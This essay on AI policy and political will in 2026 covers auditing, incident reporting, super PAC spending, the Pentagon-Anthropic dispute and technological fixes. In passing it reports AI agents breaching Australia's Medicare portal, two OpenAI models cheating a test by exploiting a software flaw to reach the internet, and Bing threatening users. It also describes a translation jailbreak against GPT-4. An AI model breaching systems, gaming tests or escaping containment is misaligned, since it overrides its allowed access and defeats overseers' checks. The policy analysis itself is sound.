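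Publication is the main difference between the British and American cases. Burnham's office published the letter on the day he quoted it, so anyone could compare his account with the original. CAISSI no longer publishes its test reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has influenced them. ABC News contrasts this with American car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. A law requiring CAISSI to publish a summary of every completed test would make interference easier to detect while letting CAISSI stay close to the White House. The summaries could omit details that would help an attacker.

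In Britain, the government's ties to AI companies could weaken the independence of its checks. The October announcement combined money for safety with money for British AI companies. It also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The lab is separate from AISI, but ministers who want the credits to continue may be reluctant to antagonise the companies. AISI also needs their cooperation to test their models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

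### Incidents that governments learn about late

Even a well-staffed public body cannot investigate an incident it does not know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

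During those months, Australian officials could not trace what the agent had done, warn anyone affected or look for similar activity elsewhere. Evidence can also be lost during a delay, because many organisations delete computer logs after a few months. The delay mattered even though the effects were minor, because officials could not confirm that they were minor until they knew about the breach.

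The EU had a similar experience with the Hugging Face break-in in July. Stan explains that two OpenAI models, trying to cheat on a test, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

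The office could not yet use most of them, because they took effect days after the intrusion became public. The Act's disputed exemption for research might also have excused OpenAI from reporting. The case is therefore better evidence of a gap in the law than of slow work by the AI Office.

Fast reporting also helps other developers. For example, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. A regulator that learned of such a case within days could ask every developer to look for the same fault. If the regulator learned of it after three months, other companies might have run thousands more tests with the same faulty setup.

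Companies also influence what the public learns from outside evaluators. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Some of the redactions may have been necessary to protect security or trade secrets. A public body with access to the full text could judge whether they were, and tell the public whether the missing passages changed the conclusion.

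Gao describes two other EU tools for gathering information. One lets anyone complain about a suspected breach within the AI Office's remit, and the other is for companies that build products on someone else's model. These could reveal faults that a developer had missed or kept quiet. They are less likely to reveal what happens inside a closed test, where the only evidence may come from employees and the system's own logs.

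National authorities are often less prepared than the AI Office. By March 2026, seven months after the August 2025 deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for the AI Act. National authorities will enforce many of the rules for companies and public bodies that use high-risk AI systems. If they are unprepared, a hospital's misuse of a well-built model could go unnoticed even if the AI Office had examined the model thoroughly.

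### Private auditors

Governments struggle to hire specialists because AI companies pay them far more. Brundage and colleagues therefore want private organisations to do most of the checking, with public bodies setting the standards and disciplining bad auditors. Private firms audit large companies' accounts under a similar system in the United States. Private firms might adapt faster to new kinds of model, and dividing the work would keep any one government office from controlling all the information about AI safety.

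METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

The White House accord could quickly increase demand for auditors. An auditor who starts just before the accord's December deadline will have at most a few weeks before the January board reviews. That is enough time for level 1, but level 2 requires months of work.

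The biggest weakness is payment, because an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the next contract. Accounting firms had this problem with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from jobs at the companies they audit. They also argue that a lead auditor should not own shares in the company, though many AI specialists do.

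Another common rule discourages auditors from taking more than 10% or 15% of their income from one client. This rule is hard to follow when there are so few large AI developers. If one firm audited nine companies for equal fees, each company would supply 11% of the firm's audit income. If three firms divided the same work equally, each client would supply a third of its auditor's audit income. More auditors would give developers more choice, but each auditor would depend more on each client unless it had plenty of other business.

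An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For one group of factories, researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

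The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Inspectors can also repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about an AI company's safety culture. Still, AI regulators could copy the basic arrangement by charging every developer a fee, assigning auditors to developers and paying a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit, but the White House accord leaves that dependence in place.

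*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that assess AI or could sell related services, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These authors may benefit if governments follow their advice. But they also recommend rules that would restrict their organisations, and their warnings about conflicts of interest agree with the evidence from Gujarat.

Private auditing cannot replace public authority. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault can report it to the company's board, but only someone with legal power can make an unwilling company withdraw the model. Regulators also need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, American regulators delegated much of the aircraft's safety certification to Boeing. Independent auditors would have fewer conflicts of interest than Boeing's employees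 did, but a regulator that relied entirely on them could still miss the auditors' mistakes.

### Countries with few testers

Most countries have no body like AISI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the African states for which it had data. Several countries had teams that respond to computer security incidents, but the continent had no dedicated AI safety institute.

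These countries cannot rely only on tests done elsewhere, because some failures depend on language. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. It gave harmful answers to 53% of the requests in Zulu, compared with fewer than 1% in English. GPT-4 is now old, and developers such as Anthropic have since added translated examples to their filters' training data. But a tester who speaks only English cannot check whether such measures work in Zulu, or whether a model's ordinary medical advice in Zulu is accurate.

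African governments may also have different priorities. Segun and colleagues describe AI-altered audio during Kenya's 2022 election and AI-made hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray War. A laboratory that focuses on biological weapons and hacking could miss these dangers. The paper also cites an attempt, reported by OpenAI, to influence Ghana's presidential election with articles and comments written by ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the users responsible. Ghana's authorities could see the posts, but only OpenAI had the chat records.

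Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union. They also call for public education and for policies that protect the people most vulnerable to harm from AI. A joint institute would let countries share scarce specialists. If each of the African Union's 55 members paid $50,000 a year, the institute would have an annual budget of $2.75 million. By the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that would pay for four to nine level 1 audits, but the institute would also need money for staff training and its other programmes.

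Language tests are a practical place to start because they need only the access an ordinary customer has. The institute could publish the results without a developer's permission and warn hospitals or election officials about a particular product. Persuading the developer to fix any faults the tests find would be harder, since one small country offers it little revenue. African Union governments would have more influence if they agreed not to buy a product until it passed the shared tests.

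## Where does political will come from, and can it work against safeguards?

Governments could refuse to buy an AI product until it passes a shared test, but someone first has to propose this to ministers at a moment when they are ready to act. Political scientists studied how such moments arise long before general-purpose AI existed, and the events of 2026 offer a chance to test their theories.

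### How an issue reaches the point of decision

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that three processes run largely independently of each other. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes them as "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they should solve. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to support. A measure has its best chance when the three come together in a "policy window". Windows are brief, so supporters usually need to have a measure ready before a crisis.

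Later researchers split the policy window into an agenda window, when people attach a proposal to a problem, and a decision window, when supporters have to win votes and get past anyone with a veto. A legislature can therefore hold many hearings on AI without passing a law on it.

Disasters often create opportunities for policy change, but Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) shows that some do so much more effectively than others. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over a law on oil spills. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to less policy change because its harm was hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarised.

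Birkland defines a potential "focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) add that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of the problem usually has to build up first. Attention is not enough either. School shootings in the United States dominate the news but often lead to no change in the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

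Kingdon's theory predicts that governments will respond to an AI incident with whatever measures are already available. Birkland's predicts that they will respond more strongly to visible harm to identifiable people than to a break-in that nobody notices for months.

| | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could see | Oil on beaches and wildlife | Altered pictures on a public site | Very little |
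| Who suffered | Communities on one coast | People in the pictures | Scattered organisations |
| When officials found out | At once | Within days | Sometimes months later |
| What followed | A new federal law in 1990 | An EU ban from December 2026 | Mostly voluntary promises and the use of existing laws, so far |

### What governments did after the summer's incidents

The White House got its voluntary accord, the European Commission sent formal requests for information, and Britain promised its AI Security Institute more money. Australia was planning tougher rules in November, after learning about the Medicare breach. The main AI safety bill in the US Congress was still pending in mid-October.

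Kingdon's theory fits this well, because neither government had to invent a response in the middle of a crisis. The Commission could demand documents because the EU had passed the AI Act two years earlier. The White House had no such law, so it used practices that several companies had already adopted.

The contrast with Grok also supports Birkland, but it has other explanations. The EU was already amending the AI Act when the Grok scandal broke, so lawmakers could add a ban to a pending bill. Defining a fake nude is also much easier than writing a rule for everything an AI agent might do.

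Both theories are flexible enough to explain many outcomes after the fact. Signé reports that critics of Kingdon's framework question whether anyone can test it. Birkland has called his own early theory "rather mechanistic" because it suggested that events lead governments to learn about the real problem. DeLeo and colleagues warn that even a new law does not prove that a government has learned, since many such laws just give existing programmes more money.

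### Voters and campaign money

Most people say they favour safety when a pollster doesn't mention a downside. When Gallup presented Americans with a trade-off in spring 2025, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But Gallup did not specify how much slower development would be or who would bear the losses from the delay. The poll also did not measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

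Politicians may respond to only some of these concerns. Signé cites Schiff (2024), who found that social media discussion of AI's economic effects influenced Congress's agenda, but discussion of AI's ethics did not.

American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. This is strong evidence of anger about data centres but much weaker evidence of support for filters or audits, because a person can oppose a data centre over electricity bills or noise without having any view on biological weapons. Post and colleagues' definition implies that political will must be judged separately for each measure.

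The AI industry was also spending heavily on the elections through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees worked against each other.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
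| Spending in the Bores race | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on the condition that none of the money go toward elections.

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. By Sledge's count, the two networks of super PACs spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Stan's figures for that race add up to slightly more. Bores lost, though the side supporting him spent almost twice as much as the side opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a rejection of it.

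The networks then became more cautious. A week before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to its contested races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

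However, election results may understate the effect of the money, because it could also deter other lawmakers from proposing AI rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that one aim of the industry's super PACs is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill.

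### Competition with China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that if the United States slows its AI companies, Chinese companies will catch up. China could then gain a military and economic advantage, and the world's most capable models might come from developers with weaker safeguards. This competition between countries resembles the race between companies, except that no government can impose a common rule on both countries.

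The lead is small enough to make the worry reasonable. Britain's AISI found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. A rule that stopped all American development for three months would use up roughly half of that lead. But few proposed safeguards would stop development. A company can work on its next model during a required three-month test of a finished one, so it loses sales more than research time. A rule to protect model weights could even preserve the American lead, because a foreign spy who steals the weights gets the model without developing it.

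*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that China already required developers to register models and label AI-made content, while the US federal government required neither. China's rules also serve censorship, so they are a poor measure of how much its government cares about safety. But they do show that a country can regulate AI companies and remain a serious competitor.

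Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argues that an international agreement is in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the others to follow rules. He told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that countries had managed nuclear risks this way. Participants at the second Singapore conference, who included researchers from Chinese and American companies, made the more modest claim that research on managing AI's risks often benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage, at least where it does not involve sensitive intellectual property.

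Rival countries could plausibly cooperate on some safety research. A better way to stop models from helping with a pandemic virus protects both China and the United States, and neither loses much if the other uses it. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) suggested methods of verifying agreements as another promising area for cooperation. Other safety research is harder to share. A test for dangerous hacking skills can reveal new ways to attack, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

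Shared research would not stop either country from racing. Nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could count missiles, whereas nobody can yet reliably verify what a large group of chips has computed. The countries' common interest is therefore a good reason to cooperate on research now, but a weaker reason to expect a treaty soon.

### Repeals, delays and overrides

Governments can also withdraw safeguards. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration said the order's burdens would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in AI.

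Casper and colleagues warned the following month that the repeal might permanently stall a proposed rule on reporting AI models and computing power. Presidents can issue or repeal executive orders without a vote in Congress, so Biden's successor could undo the work as quickly as Biden had acted.

A statute is harder to repeal, but lawmakers can postpone it. The EU's AI Omnibus, adopted in 2026, moved the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. Supporters said that the technical standards were not ready and that companies could not comply with rules nobody had explained. Most member states were also behind schedule, which supported their case. Critics replied that people would go another 16 months without protections the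 EU had promised.

The Omnibus also contained the ban that followed the Grok scandal, so the same package weakened one set of safeguards and strengthened another. European political will in 2026 therefore can't be described simply as rising or falling.

In the United States, the main fight has been over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of overriding state laws argue that 50 sets of rules would be hardest on small companies, and that the same model is used in every state. Opponents argue that Congress has no federal standard to replace them.

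These arguments are compatible. A single national standard would make sense if it were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced, but overriding those laws without setting a standard would leave a gap. States can also change their AI laws without federal pressure. Colorado repealed and replaced its law, according to a law firm's note that *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites.

### Anthropic's draft bill

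AI companies make their own policy proposals as well as supporting or opposing other people's. Signé describes work by Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because these companies can influence which problems get attention, offer solutions and lobby for them.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress is a good example. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had several objections:

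- Evaluators of AI models would not need a licence.
- The government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court.
- The bill would override some state laws.

Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

The second objection seems the most serious. By the time officials can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it, especially if someone has already published the model's weights. But there is also a case for involving a court, because a government that can block any model by declaring it dangerous could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Even a fairly weak federal law would bind companies that never signed the White House accord, though the gain would be smaller if the law overrode stronger state rules.

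### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the same year, the US government used its power as a customer against Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The company's terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

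Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
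| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The label also bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Public purchasing can reward safeguards, but in this case Anthropic lost business because it kept its restrictions.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Anthropic builds restrictions into both Claude and its contracts, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. A commander might reasonably worry about depending on software that could refuse an order during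 a battle.

Anthropic feared that the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. It also objected when the Pentagon labeled it a supply risk. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought another company's model, but the label pushes other businesses to stop using Claude too. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that American companies will risk punishment whenever they refuse a demand from the Pentagon.

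Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation made under the other law, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks. It also found that the department had acted over an essential contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

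On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he failed to provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had found that the company received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

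On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by then, and for now the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

Someone can agree with the Pentagon about who should make military decisions and still object to the label. A private company is an odd choice to set limits on surveillance, since voters cannot remove its directors and later managers could drop the limits. Congress could write those limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Until it does, a company's contract may be one of the few obstacles to a lawful but dangerous use of AI, and other companies have now seen the harm a company can suffer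 for keeping such a term.

### How much evidence should come first?

Many disputes about AI rules are partly about whether officials know enough to act. Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" measures. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument about marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

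There is a good case for waiting. A mistaken rule uses money and staff that could have reduced a real danger, and it may remain in place for years after experts reject it, as compulsory password changes did. Large companies can also bear the cost of a bad rule more easily than small competitors.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many have worked for AI companies or received funding from them. A good record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

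They also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and note that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the original article did not disclose. The undisclosed ties are a fair criticism, but they do not make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence of deaths that had already happened, whereas some of the most feared AI disasters have never occurred.

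Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer can do with an AI system, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can put in its products. Process rules govern how the developer works, and are more like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

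They listed 15 policy goals of this kind and compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025. By their scoring, the EU fully met nine goals, while the United States met only one, by having an AI safety institute.

California's experience suggests that the two camps can agree on some measures. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. He said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for a registry and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal gave regulators no particular role in either.

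The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only months later, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting. A government that does not require companies to report evidence may be waiting for evidence that already exists.

Process rules have costs. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", but they also list independent risk assessments, and even a basic outside audit may cost $300,000 or more. That is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up, so thresholds based on a developer's size or spending matter.

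More incident reporting will not settle the hardest cases. Suppose a substantive rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Incident reports are unlikely to show whether the true reduction is 0.2 points or 0.02. The disaster could happen while regulators wait for proof, but the same arithmetic could justify an expensive rule against almost any imaginable catastrophe.

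Legislators could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger stricter rules. For example, a law could require outside inspection of every developer's test networks if AI agents escaped from more than a set number of tests in a year. Companies would know the terms before an incident, and officials would have a measure ready when the next policy window opened. Someone would still have to count the escapes honestly, and a later government could change the threshold.

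## Can a technical fix work without political change?

Companies may adopt a safeguard without a law or a campaign if it is cheap and plainly works. This is the strongest case against the claim that technical solutions need political will, and it long predates general-purpose AI. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Alvin Weinberg, who directed the American nuclear research centre Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that it is often easier to invent a device than to change how people behave.

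Weinberg thought social problems were hard because solving them means persuading many people to act differently, often against their short-term interests. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to build an atomic bomb, organising the scientists was relatively simple. Weinberg used the term "technological fix" for a device that gets around a social problem without changing people's attitudes.

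His clearest example was contraception. A woman who uses the pill has to remember it every day, but she has to be persuaded to get an intrauterine device only once. Similarly, post-quantum encryption spread through web browsers because a few companies switched it on for everybody.

Weinberg also conceded that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they solve part of a problem for a while and may create another. He agreed with his critics that putting a fix into effect "requires a positive social action" and that technology would never replace social engineering. But he thought technology could make hard problems less hard and give people more time to deal with them.

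He was too optimistic about some of his fixes. He had little doubt that huge nuclear-powered desalination plants would appear on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years. Large desalination plants are now common in the Gulf states, but hardly any run on nuclear power.

### Three rules for a technological fix

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed three rules in *Nature* for recognising problems that technology can fix. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains how they compared vaccination, which has been very successful, with the teaching of reading, which has improved slowly despite much research.

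- The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine does nearly all the work of preventing a disease, so it succeeds even in a badly run health system. A reading method depends much more on the teacher and the school.
- People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial measures. Anyone can see that polio has disappeared from a country, but no method of teaching reading has won lasting agreement that it works best.
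- Research must improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccine researchers have built on the same basic technology for over two centuries, and reading researchers have nothing comparable.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data works well when the danger lies in precise knowledge. A model that never learned a fact cannot produce it from memory, wherever it is run. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use such a fact if someone supplied it. Data filtering also works poorly against abusive language. A content filter blocks harmful answers directly, but only on services that run it. Provenance marking does the least by itself, because platforms have to show the mark and viewers have to notice it and care.

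The measurement rule is harder for AI safeguards to meet. Testers can check a filter against fake nudes by requesting some and counting how many they get. For biological weapons, they have to use harmless substitutes, and they can't count the attacks a filter prevented. They also can't easily count how many people a provenance mark saved from being deceived. Pielke points out in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that even vaccines can lose the advantage of visible results, because people who have never seen polio have to trust public health officials about the danger. Safeguards against AI disasters that have never happened have this problem from the start.

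Content filters meet the third rule most easily because engineers have been improving classifiers for decades. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore redesign a working filter to use much less compute. Provenance marking combines digital signatures, which are old and well understood, with watermarks, which attackers can still weaken. Developers have long cleaned training data to improve quality, but they have much less experience removing dangerous knowledge from the largest models.

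A content filter against a clearly defined harm, such as sexualised images of real people, comes closest to meeting all three rules. Data filtering comes next, at least for precise knowledge. Provenance marking is furthest from meeting them because its effect depends so much on what other people do with the mark.

Sarewitz said technologies that meet the rules are "better able to overcome the political and organizational obstacles" to progress. Yet xAI did not apply an adequate filter to Grok, though its competitors had one. The rules are a better guide to whether a technology works than to whether its owner will use it. Parents usually want the protection a vaccine offers, while many Grok users wanted the pictures a filter would have blocked.

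### Seat belts

American seat belts are a good test of the general claim, because they worked long before most people used them. Carmakers first installed belts in the late 1950s, and the federal government required them in new cars from 1968, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. NHTSA is the US road safety agency. By 1968 the three-point belt, which crosses the lap and chest, had existed for nearly a decade, according to the motoring club AAA Northeast, but no state required adults to wear one.

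| Year | Law | People wearing belts |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Belts compulsory in new cars for 11 years | About 11% |
| 1984 | New York passes the first state law on wearing them | 14% |
| 1987 | 31 states have passed such laws since 1984 | 42% |
| 2000 | Every state except New Hampshire has a law for adults | 71% |
| 2025 | Still every state except New Hampshire | 91.3% |

The figures up to 1987 come from a survey of drivers in 19 cities, and the later ones from national surveys that include front-seat passengers. Changes of a few points between the two series mean little, but use tripled between 1984 and 1987 within the 19-city survey.

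NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports that wearing a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%. If everyone had the same chance of a serious crash, the same belts would prevent about 6% of front-seat deaths when 14% of occupants wore them and about 41% when 91% did.

The few people who still don't wear seat belts are also in the most danger. In 2024, about 9% of front-seat occupants did not wear belts, but they accounted for nearly 40% of daytime front-seat deaths. Not wearing a belt would by itself raise their share of deaths only to about 15%, so these people must also tend to have worse crashes.

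Persuasion alone raised seat belt use much less than laws did. In the late 1970s, an industry group spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan and raised use by 4 or 5 percentage points. In Australia, laws raised it from just over 20% to about 75%.

Laws do not explain all of the rise in seat belt use, though. In its 1988 survey, NHTSA found that 50.8% of drivers wore belts in areas with laws and 34.3% in areas without them. Even the lower figure was more than twice the national rate in 1984, so publicity and changing habits probably mattered too. By 2025 the gap had nearly closed. Use was 91.9% in states where police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt and 88.7% in the others, with overlapping margins of error.

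A defender of Weinberg could say that the seat belt was the wrong fix, because drivers have to choose to wear it on every trip. Engineers tried to remove that choice with an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had pulled out or fastened their belts. NHTSA required interlocks in new cars from August 1973. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that 67% of drivers in these cars wore belts, compared with 28% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light.

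NHTSA introduced the seat belt interlock with little testing, when most of the public was not convinced that belts were worth wearing. Many drivers hated the interlock and disconnected it, and in 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it. Thirty years later, NHTSA and carmakers were still wary of technology that drivers might find intrusive. An AI filter that refuses too many ordinary questions could cause a similar backlash and leave people less willing to accept a better filter later.

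Airbags fit Weinberg's idea better, since a driver doesn't have to do anything. But they became standard only after the government intervened. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but offered to drop the requirement if states covering two thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers hoped to avoid the requirement, so they paid for a massive lobbying campaign for belt laws and supplied much of the political will behind them. The states missed the target, and drivers eventually got both belt laws and airbags.

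Even small improvements involve politics. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) postponed new rules on belt reminders until September 2028. Carmakers had petitioned for more time to redesign and test their systems, including reminders that some had already installed voluntarily.

### A safer model that customers preferred

One AI safety technique spread because it made a better product. In 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained further using people's judgements of the model's answers. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of the company's customers preferred InstructGPT to ordinary models of similar size. In one comparison, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than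 130 times larger.

OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, and Anthropic and DeepMind used it for their own assistants, though no law required it. The original GPT-3 had learned to continue a piece of text, so it could be awkward to use. The new training taught models to do what the user asked, and the customers who paid for this improvement received most of the benefit.

This makes InstructGPT weaker evidence about safeguards that refuse requests. Leike notes that the comparison did not account for content restrictions, which can make a model less useful to some customers. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used. The products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason. Still, InstructGPT was easier to use as well as safer in some ways. Together with seat belts,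 it suggests that a safety benefit to the user is not enough to get a technology adopted if using it is a nuisance.

### Lowering the alignment tax

An aligned system tries to do what people want it to do. Building one instead of an unaligned system can take more money, developers' time or computing power, or reduce performance. This extra burden is called the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to choose the unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where an aligned system is useless and the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

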